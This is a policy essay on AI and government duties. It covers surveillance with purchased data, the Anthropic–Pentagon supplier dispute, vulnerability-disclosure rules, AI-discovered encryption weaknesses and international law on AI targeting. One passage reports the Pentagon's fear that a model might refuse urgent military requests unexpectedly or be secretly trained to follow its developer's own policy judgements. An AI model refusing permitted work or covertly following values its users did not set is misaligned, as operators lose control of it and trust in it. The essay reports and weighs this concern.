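The meaning of "all lawful uses" depends on what the law prohibits. Suppose a defence intelligence agency buys the location records of millions of American phones from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data. The records come from ordinary apps and carry no names. The agency also buys records of the websites people have visited.

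An analyst could identify a phone's owner by hand, since usually only one person spends every night at one address and every working day at another. Doing this for a whole city would take too long. A frontier model could do it for everyone, match the phones to the browsing records, and write a short profile of each person's religion, health and politics. Each step uses data the agency has bought on the open market.

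Much of this is probably lawful. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location records from a phone company. But in that case the government had compelled the company to hand over the records, and agencies argue that buying data is different. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought. It also said its staff had searched its American location data five times in two and a half years.

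The NSA acknowledged in a letter released in January 2024 that it bought records of internet connections within the United States, but said it did not buy location data from phones known to be in the country. Federal law restricts phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government, but those restrictions generally do not apply to brokers who get similar data from apps. In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it. Congress banned brokers that year from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries.

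The Privacy Act restricts government records of how citizens exercise their right to free speech, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. Officials who used profiles of citizens to punish them for their views would violate the First Amendment. Executive rules also govern the sensitive data that intelligence agencies buy.

Under an "all lawful uses" term, the agency's own lawyers would decide whether the profiling was lawful. No judge would review it first, because the agency would not apply for a warrant. The broker is being paid, so it would have no reason to object, and the people in the records would not know about it. In practice, the term permits whatever the government's lawyers believe is lawful, at least until somebody discovers the programme and gets a court to hear the case.

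Anthropic's clause would have forbidden profiling a whole city, because that is mass surveillance of Americans on any ordinary reading. It is less clear whether the clause would have covered a search for 300 people who had visited one mosque. OpenAI's revised terms come closer to settling that case because they mention purchased data. Neither company's limit protects foreigners abroad, though brokers sell their location data too.

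### The case against a supplier's veto

Suppose the owners of an AI company oppose a military alliance, and the company's terms forbid using its model to defend a particular ally. The company would then have a say in whether the country can keep its promise, even though the Senate has ratified the treaty and voters have elected a president who supports it. Voters can't remove the company's chief executive the way they can remove a president. Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would object to this one.

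Katsas wrote that, whatever the merits of Anthropic's concerns, it is up to the president and the defence secretary to balance the "competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

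Soldiers also need to know what their tools will do. Katsas warned of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model helping defend a ship might mistake an urgent request for one it should refuse. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to follow the company's own moral and policy judgements.

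Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version before installing it, and that an installed version doesn't change. This addresses most of the worry about secret changes, but tests can't cover every situation in a war, so a model could still refuse unexpectedly. The best response is to require suppliers to disclose every trained refusal and let the military test for it. NSPM-11 has since imposed some requirements of this kind. A written promise not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans can't make a model refuse unexpectedly during a war.

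The democratic argument is harder to answer, though "veto" overstates the power Anthropic had. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and several were available. When a company refuses to sell, the government can't use its product but can still carry out the policy. If only one company had a model good enough for an essential task, its refusal would block the policy, and the government would have a much better case for compelling the company by statute.

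### The case for refusal

Suppliers have refused governments before. From about 2011, several drug makers stopped American states from getting their products for executions, although elected legislatures had authorised the death penalty. Some states postponed executions, and others turned to different drugs or methods. Few people thought the companies had usurped the legislatures' authority, since nobody is obliged to sell a product for a purpose they find abhorrent.

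An AI developer may also know things that its customer doesn't. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from how "these particular models behave", including how they fail. On this view, a developer that states its product's limits is not dictating policy, just as a crane maker isn't when it states a maximum load. This defence fits limits on autonomous weapons well but limits on surveillance less well, because a perfectly reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective, and Anthropic would presumably still object.

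For surveillance, the company has to rely on the claim that the law lags behind the technology. The purchased-data example supports this. Congress wrote most privacy law when profiling a city was too expensive for anyone to do, so its silence does not show that legislators considered the practice and approved it. Until they update the law, a company's refusal at least keeps its own staff and product out of the programme.

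Refusal has also had political effects. Through the dispute, the public learned what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do, and senators then drafted limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A group of 149 former judges filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

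But a company can keep refusing only as long as it can afford to. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the bans could cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. It could survive this, and investors reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion a few months later. A small supplier with one large military customer probably could not. Trade associations told the same court that their members feared similar treatment. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, companies will have more reason to keep their objections private or not to object at all.

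Commercial interest can also lead a company to loosen its limits on government use. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions to keep the Pentagon as a customer. In a worse financial year, it might have dropped the last two as well, and the public would have had no say in that decision either.

On balance, a supplier's refusal is legitimate as long as the government can buy elsewhere, but that alternative also makes the refusal a weak restraint. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with companies that accepted its terms. If every capable developer had refused, it could not have done so, but the democratic objection would have been at its strongest.

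### Who could enforce the limits

If the Pentagon had kept Anthropic's terms in the contract and then broken them by running the location records of Ruth and everyone else in her city through Claude, the claim for breach of contract would belong to Anthropic or to the company that resold Claude to the Pentagon. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would probably never find out. If it did find out, it might prefer a quiet settlement to suing a large customer. Ruth could not make Anthropic sue, and she could not normally sue under the contract herself.

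An "all lawful uses" clause gives her no more protection, because it only requires the Pentagon to obey laws that already bind it. If she tried to enforce those laws, she would face the same problems of standing and secrecy.

Lin enforced duties against the government in a national security dispute, despite the president's declared wishes. But the government owed those duties to Anthropic, which had a right to speak freely and to answer the accusations before being punished. People under surveillance benefit indirectly, because companies that can speak without fear are more likely to reveal what a government has asked them to do.

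Congress could turn Anthropic's two limits into law and let people sue agencies that break them. The Senate committee's defence bill would partly do the first. A contract could also let the people it protects enforce it, but the Pentagon has no reason to offer that clause, and a supplier that wants the Pentagon's business has little reason to ask for it.

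## Whether a government must disclose the security flaws it knows of

AI companies find security flaws and report them to governments, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026 with weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. A government that learns of a flaw can help people fix it or use it against a rival, but it can't do both for long.

Suppose an intelligence agency finds that it can take over a popular phone by sending it a certain text message. A rival country's foreign minister carries this phone, and so do millions of the agency's own citizens. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the citizens get an update and the agency loses its access to the minister's phone. If it keeps quiet, the citizens stay exposed to any criminal or foreign service that finds the same flaw. Officials call this choice between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret for the government's own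 use an "equities decision", because it weighs competing interests, or "equities".

Part of the damage from an encryption flaw is permanent. A spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once someone finds a method, so a fix protects only the messages people send afterwards.

### How the United States decides

The best-known equities decision went badly. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, using a hacking tool called EternalBlue. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tools, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers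 and demanded payment. English hospitals that had not installed the fix cancelled thousands of appointments. *Auditing the Government’s Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law journal article, uses WannaCry and the later NotPetya attack to show how often the interests in these decisions conflict.

The Shadow Brokers' leaks added to demands for openness, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). In November 2017, the White House published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). The Washington Times (2017) called the charter the government's first public explanation of how it decides whether to disclose security flaws. The charter favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

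A ten-member board decides whether the US government will disclose a flaw. Its members come from the Pentagon, the CIA, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House budget office, and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, runs the secretariat. An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation, and the others have five working days to object. If they can't agree, the board votes, and a member that loses can appeal within the National Security Council's system. The board must reconsider every flaw it keeps secret once a year.

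The board weighs four groups of criteria when deciding whether to disclose a flaw. The first covers how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and whether users would install a fix. The second covers the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations, including whether other methods would work as well. The third and fourth cover the damage to relations with companies and with other countries if people learned that the government had known about the flaw.

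The exceptions are broad. Agreements with partners and "sensitive operations" can exempt a flaw from the board's review, so a company that sells a hacking tool to an agency can make secrecy a condition of sale. The full list of exceptions is classified. The process covers only flaws discovered after 16 February 2010, although agencies may submit older ones.

Congress has required some reporting since 2019. According to the statute's text on CustomsMobile, the Director of National Intelligence must send the intelligence committees a classified report each year with the number of flaws that agencies submitted, the number they disclosed and, by category, the number they left out under the exceptions. A public appendix must give the number disclosed and the number that companies are known to have fixed. Under a "nonduplication" provision in the text on Congress.wiki, the Director may skip the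 report in years when Congress has already received the same information.

ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Ten of them were from earlier years and had been reconsidered by the board, so repeat reviews do sometimes change the result. The appendix gives the number fixed as "unknown". It also omits how many flaws the government kept, because the law requires that figure to be reported only in secret, so the public can't tell whether 39 is most of the total or a small part. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them before disclosing them.

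It is unclear whether the process still works as the charter describes. The charter put the White House cybersecurity coordinator in charge, and the White House abolished that post in 2018, though the charter allows for a successor. The law required public appendices going back to 2018, but Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* found that only the 2023 appendix had appeared. The 39 disclosures show that the process was running in 2023, but not how it has run since.

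Even if the board follows the charter exactly, nobody outside government can make it disclose a flaw. The charter is an executive rule, and the statute requires reports about the board's decisions but does not limit them. In 2017, members of both parties proposed the PATCH Act, which would have written the process into law, but Congress did not pass it. An American hospital harmed by WannaCry would also have struggled to win damages from the government, because keeping a flaw secret is very probably a discretionary act, for which the government is immune.

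### Duties in Europe and China

The EU places a stricter duty on companies. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. They must report it to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also tell their users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The law exempts products made exclusively for defence or national security, and it does not require an intelligence service that finds a flaw in a commercial phone to report it.

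While legislators were negotiating the Act, dozens of security experts objected that it would give governments a running list of unfixed flaws, which spies might use or thieves might steal. The final text lets authorities delay passing on the details in some cases. It also covers only flaws that attackers already use, so the list should be fairly short.

Since September 2021, China has required suppliers of network products to tell the industry ministry about a flaw within 48 hours of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The rule also bars people from sharing an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. When engineers at Alibaba found a severe flaw in the widely used Log4j software in 2021, they told its American maintainers first, and the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. Researchers at the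 Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, later traced how reports under the rule reach a branch of China's main civilian intelligence service, so a rule that appears to protect consumers can give government hackers flaws to exploit.

| Rule | Who must report | Which flaws | To whom | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US equities process | Government agencies | New flaws, with secret exceptions | An internal board | The executive |
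| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | Flaws that attackers are exploiting | A national response team and ENISA | National regulators |
| China's 2021 rule | Suppliers of network products | Any flaw in their products | The industry ministry | Chinese authorities |

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has come closest to placing an enforceable duty on a state. In June 2021 it considered a law that let the police of Baden-Württemberg hack phones to read messages. The judges held that the constitution obliges the state to help protect people's devices against attack by others, and that the state therefore needs rules for weighing that protection against the police's interest in leaving a flaw unfixed. The court did not require the police to report every flaw immediately, and it dismissed the case because the complainants had not shown that existing law was inadequate. Even so, people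 in Germany, unlike Americans, can ask a court whether an equities process is good enough.

### The chance that somebody else finds the flaw

The best argument for keeping flaws secret is that spies need them. An agency that can break into one minister's phone has less reason to demand that manufacturers weaken everyone's phones. If the agency discloses the flaw that lets it do this, its rivals will not disclose theirs in return. Whether secrecy is worth the risk to the public depends a good deal on how soon someone else will find the same flaw.

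Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined about 200 secret flaws, with working exploits, from a private group of researchers. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and published about 5.7% of them. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, Android phones and the encryption software OpenSSL, and estimated that someone else discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year.

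If others find a flaw with the same probability *r* each year, the chance that they find it within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Over three years:

- at 5.7% a year, 1 − 0.943³ = 0.16, or about 16%
- at 20% a year, 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, or about 49%

An agency that keeps 100 such flaws for three years should therefore expect others to find about 16 of them at the lower rate and 49 at the higher one.

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. RAND compared one secret collection of flaws with those the public knew about. The other researchers counted duplicate reports to software makers about products that many people search for flaws, often for a reward. Neither method detects a foreign agency that finds a flaw and keeps it secret, so the true rates are probably higher. The formula also assumes that the rate never changes, but the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL went unreported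 for two years until 2014, when two teams found it independently within days of each other.

AI could raise the rate at which different parties find the same flaw by making searches cheaper and more alike. Human experts search differently because they have their own habits and specialities, but two governments that run similar models over the same open-source code may well find many of the same flaws.

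The evidence so far is indirect. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, a report from Sonatype, which sells security tools, notes that Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of flaws, more than 99% of them still secret. In June, the research group Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice.

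Anthropic counted more than 23,000 findings from the programme, Project Glasswing, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that only 126 had led to published entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of flaws. Some findings may be duplicates or too minor to list, and others may be waiting for a fix. The magazine also reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same as for flaws in general. That figure is reassuring about attackers but does not measure rediscovery. Agencies that rely on the 5.7% rediscovery rate from 2017 and critics who say AI has raised it to 20% are therefore both guessing.

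The guess about how quickly others find the same flaws affects how often the equities board should review the ones it keeps secret. An annual review makes sense if others find 5.7% of them a year. If others found 5.7% a month, they would have about half by the first review.

AI can also make disclosure less useful. Sonatype reports that attackers now need less than a day to turn a flaw into a working attack, and that fixing flaws has become a bigger problem than finding them. A manufacturer already busy with other flaws may take a long time to fix one that an agency reports. Once the manufacturer releases a fix, attackers can study it and target people who have not installed it. These problems are good reasons to plan a disclosure carefully and to help with repairs, but they hardly justify using the flaw in the meantime.

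### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately telling the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). They told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian agency. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

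The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Such a request rests on no statute that a court could interpret, and the public learned of this one only weeks later, through the press.

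On 30 November Anthropic published separate results on lattices, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. One paper described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that an independent panel of cryptographers found the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. Many people confused this work with the secret discoveries, which concern older encryption.

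On 2 December, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices announced in a joint statement on the NSA's website that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks the same day to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice.

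Britain confirmed the discovery a day later. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and "valid" and said it was unconnected to Anthropic's lattice paper. The centre had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Britain kept its timetable for replacing old encryption by 2035, which Whitehouse thought sufficient to manage the risk, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

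In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the US government. They did not say whether they had found the same ones. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Gulf News took this as apparent confirmation that they were continuing their tests.

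### What the public learned

By then the public knew that the weaknesses existed, who had found them and what to replace the older encryption with. The government and the companies had withheld which algorithms the weaknesses affect, whether an attack needs a quantum computer, how much computing it would take and when the companies found the weaknesses.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects experts' guesses about the discovery. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack that ordinary computers could run on 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common kind of encryption. His inference is uncertain because, as Matishak and Martin note, the guidance tells operators to remove certain methods without describing them as broken or weakened, and none of those methods is currently approved for the government's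 most sensitive networks. Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the rediscovery study, wrote that a reliable source had told him one 256-bit curve was "broken".

Cryptographers call a design broken if any attack on it takes less work than the design is supposed to require. The best general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A new attack that took 2¹¹⁰ steps would be about 260,000 times faster, so cryptographers could fairly call the curve broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years to carry it out. The same machine would finish an attack of 2⁷⁰ steps in about 20 minutes. People who don't know which of these attacks is closer to the real one can't tell how quickly they should act.

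Vague warnings also do harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week as investors tried to interpret the statements. Soghoian fears that panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades that cause important systems to fail. NIST, the civilian agency that sets American encryption standards, could have calmed people, but its statement of 3 December named no algorithms and appeared to address only Anthropic's published results.

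### Protective delay or secret advantage

Security researchers often give a manufacturer about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption takes far longer to fix, because thousands of organisations must replace the affected methods. If the companies had published their attack in the summer, they would have helped hostile states long before most people could protect themselves. Whitehouse estimates that post-quantum encryption covers about 70% of British internet traffic, so many of the companies' users are already safe, but the remaining 30% is a good reason to withhold the method for now.

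An intelligence agency could give the same reason while reading its rivals' messages. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s it helped strengthen DES, an American encryption standard, against a form of attack that it kept secret and that academics did not publish until about 1990. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) describe how the NSA later subverted Dual_EC_DRBG, a public standard for generating random numbers, so that it could easily decrypt supposedly secure messages. In 2015 the company Juniper revealed that intruders had altered its version of that generator, apparently so that they could spy on Juniper's customers.

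Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses the AI companies reported, and notes that only people with access to classified information can answer. If the NSA knew, its silence may have deprived the public of years of orderly preparation. He also thinks the equities process probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The charter's phrase "information systems and technologies" may be broad enough to include them, but the agencies have not said whether the board considered the weaknesses the companies reported.

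Four kinds of evidence would help to tell a protective delay from a secret advantage.

| Evidence | If the delay was protective | If the government wanted an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| When others heard | Officials soon briefed the companies that could fix the problem | Agencies secured their own systems long before they warned anyone |
| Use of the weakness | No agency used it to collect messages | Agencies used it during the delay |
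| End of the secrecy | Officials set a date or condition for publishing the details | The secrecy has no planned end |
| The request to pause | The small team passes its findings to those who can fix them | The NSA alone decides who sees them |

The public evidence on the first point mostly favours the government. The NSA warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, VandeHei reported, and it briefed Britain. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, said his company was among those that had advance information. A government that mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses would hardly have told everyone to replace the encryption that contains them. But months passed between the first private reports and the public warning, and the other three points remain unknown.

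The two motives can also coexist. The NSA has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, and it presumably does the same to them. It could urge Americans to upgrade their encryption while using the weaknesses to read foreign traffic it has already recorded. This would be easier to defend than leaving the public exposed, and it might pass Kant's publicity test, since rivals can't take back messages they have already sent.

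The intelligence committees could ask for most of this evidence in private, including the dates of each briefing and any record of use. The public could check some of it later if the companies now published hashes of their dated reports to the government. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing useful about the contents but changes if anyone alters a word. Anthropic has published such "hash commitments" for its secret Mythos findings, according to Sonatype. When the companies eventually released the reports, anyone could recompute the hashes and confirm that nobody had changed the text or the dates since the hashes were published.

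## Duties under international law

Suppose an army unlawfully kills a Canadian aid worker in a missile strike. Under the traditional rules of international law, the claim belongs to Canada, which can pursue it, settle it or drop it to save a trade deal, without asking the family. Canada may also struggle to find a court to hear the claim, because the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance for most disputes.

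It is usually clear whom an international duty binds, but it is much less common for a member of the public to hold a corresponding right or have any way to get it enforced.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Who holds the claim | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on attacks in war | States and their soldiers | Mainly other states | Military and criminal courts, and the ICJ if both states accept it |
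| Weapons reviews under Article 36 | Parties to Additional Protocol I | Other parties | In practice, hardly anyone outside the state |
| Rights to life and privacy under the civil and political rights covenant | Its parties | Individuals | National courts in some countries |
| Duty not to let others use one's territory to harm another state | All states | The injured state | The ICJ, if both states accept it |
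| Political declarations on military AI | Nobody, legally | Nobody | Nobody |

### When software proposes targets faster than officers can check them

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already applies to AI. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the law's three central rules. Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and spare civilians.

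Suppose an army's AI system recommends 300 targets a day. A proper check of one target, including recent images and signs of civilians nearby, takes an officer half an hour. Three officers working eight hours each can check 48 targets. To check all 300, they would have less than five minutes for each.

Suppose also that 5% of the recommendations are wrong, or 15 a day. If the officers properly check 48 targets chosen at random, they will on average examine two or three of the wrong ones. If the army then attacks everything else on the list, it will strike the other 12 or 13.

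An honest mistake after a careful check does not break the rule of distinction, but the army may still have broken the rule of precaution. Its commander might argue that more checking was not feasible with three officers, but the army chose how many officers to assign and how fast to strike. It could add officers or attack fewer targets. The commander's argument is weak for a warehouse that will still be there next week, but much stronger for a missile launcher that is about to fire, when nobody has half an hour to check.

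Proportionality also applies to each attack separately, so a low average of civilian deaths across 300 strikes cannot excuse one that was plainly excessive. An officer with five minutes to judge whether a strike is excessive may not know enough to do so, and is likely to defer to the machine. Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, “war”?* that people defer even more when a system seems to reason like a human.

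Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains accountable because nobody can hold a machine accountable. That is the law, but it is hard to apply. War crimes prosecutors generally have to prove that the accused meant to hit civilians or knew that the harm would be excessive, and an officer who trusted the software may have done neither. The United States, Russia, China and India have also not joined the International Criminal Court.

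Families of civilians killed in war have few ways to seek compensation themselves. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan called in an air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, which killed dozens of civilians. Germany made voluntary payments, but in 2016 its highest civil court rejected a claim for damages. It held that the law of armed conflict gives individuals no direct right to compensation from a state.

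Different rules apply to AI that advises leaders on whether to start a war. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Erskine and Miller argue that scholars and governments have concentrated on AI on the battlefield and neglected its use in deciding whether to start a war. In their example, autonomous vessels from two states react to each other and escalate into a conflict that neither government intended.

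### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use. China, Russia, Britain and France are parties to the protocol, but the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not.

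The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous ones. Turkey has been careful not to take on new obligations. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, it told other governments that the word "must" in a new text on autonomous weapons could bind each state only as far as its existing obligations did. It also said it did not accept the text as a statement of customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

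It is debatable whether software that only recommends targets is a weapon, but it is easier to call it a means or method of warfare, since it changes how an army chooses what to attack. A useful legal review would cover how officers use the software as well as the code itself. Lawyers might approve the system on the assumption that officers spend half an hour checking each target, and that approval would mean little if a commander cut the time to five minutes.

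Engineers may retrain a system after its Article 36 review, and governments have not agreed when such a change requires a new review. Article 36 does not require a state to publish or share its reviews, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a review was thorough or took place at all.

### Rights to life and privacy abroad

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives individuals rights against arbitrary killing and arbitrary interference with their privacy by states. The International Court of Justice has said that in war, the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. A strike that breaks the rule of precaution could therefore also violate the victim's right to life, if the covenant applies where the strike happens.

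Each state that joins the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights promises to respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long read this to mean that both conditions must hold. On that reading, it owes nothing under the covenant to a man its drone kills in Yemen, or to a foreigner abroad whose messages its agencies read. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, thinks either condition is enough. In 2018 it said that a state's duty to respect the right to life extends to people abroad whose right to life is affected by its military activities in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way.

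Although the American reading fits the word "and" better, the committee's is more consistent with the treaty's purpose, because a state could otherwise do to people abroad what it may not do to people at home. The ICJ agreed with the committee in 2004, at least for territory that a state occupies.

Even if the Yemeni man's family won this argument, they could not rely on the covenant in an American court, because the United States ratified it with a declaration that its rights are not enforceable there without further legislation. Neither the United States nor Britain has accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the committee. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Even where a state accepts complaints, the committee's findings are not binding judgments.

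National constitutions can impose further duties. Two Yemeni men whose relatives died in an American drone strike sued Germany because the United States relays drone signals through its Ramstein air base. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against them in July 2025, but it held that Germany can owe protection to foreigners abroad if there is a sufficient link to German state power and a serious danger that another state is systematically violating international law. If an ally ran the system with the overworked officers through a German data centre, people endangered by it might have an argument under that ruling.

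### Harm that starts on a state's territory

No state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1949, after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in 1946 and dozens of sailors died. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the court held that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships.

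The same reasoning could apply to AI. If criminals rented computers in one country and used a frontier model to attack hospitals in another, the first government would have to take reasonable steps to stop the attacks once it knew of them, though it would not have to watch every server. Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015, UN experts listed a version of it among voluntary norms.

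*Corfu Channel* also shows the limits of the available remedies. The court ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, but the two countries didn't settle the debt until the 1990s. The court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission, so a state whose hospitals are under attack can't assume that it may break into foreign servers to stop the attack. The patients have no claim of their own under this rule.

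### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that all the others accept, as Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) explains.

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts on autonomous weapons settled on elements of a possible agreement (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said these included a description of the weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures on accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to keep an assurance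 that only a human could change a system's targets and mission parameters. France later listed limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters among the missing elements.

Most governments wanted to turn these elements into a treaty. A UN General Assembly committee passed a resolution on 29 October with 163 votes in favour, and the ICRC described it as a call to negotiate an instrument (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee of the coming conference, proposed 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

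The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, KPBS reported. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by an advocacy group that favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the last night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still called for governments to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference's president confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

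The experts now have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that she also acknowledged people might see the glass as half full or half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. For now, the decision commits governments to more work but does not limit any weapons, and any one government can still veto the result.

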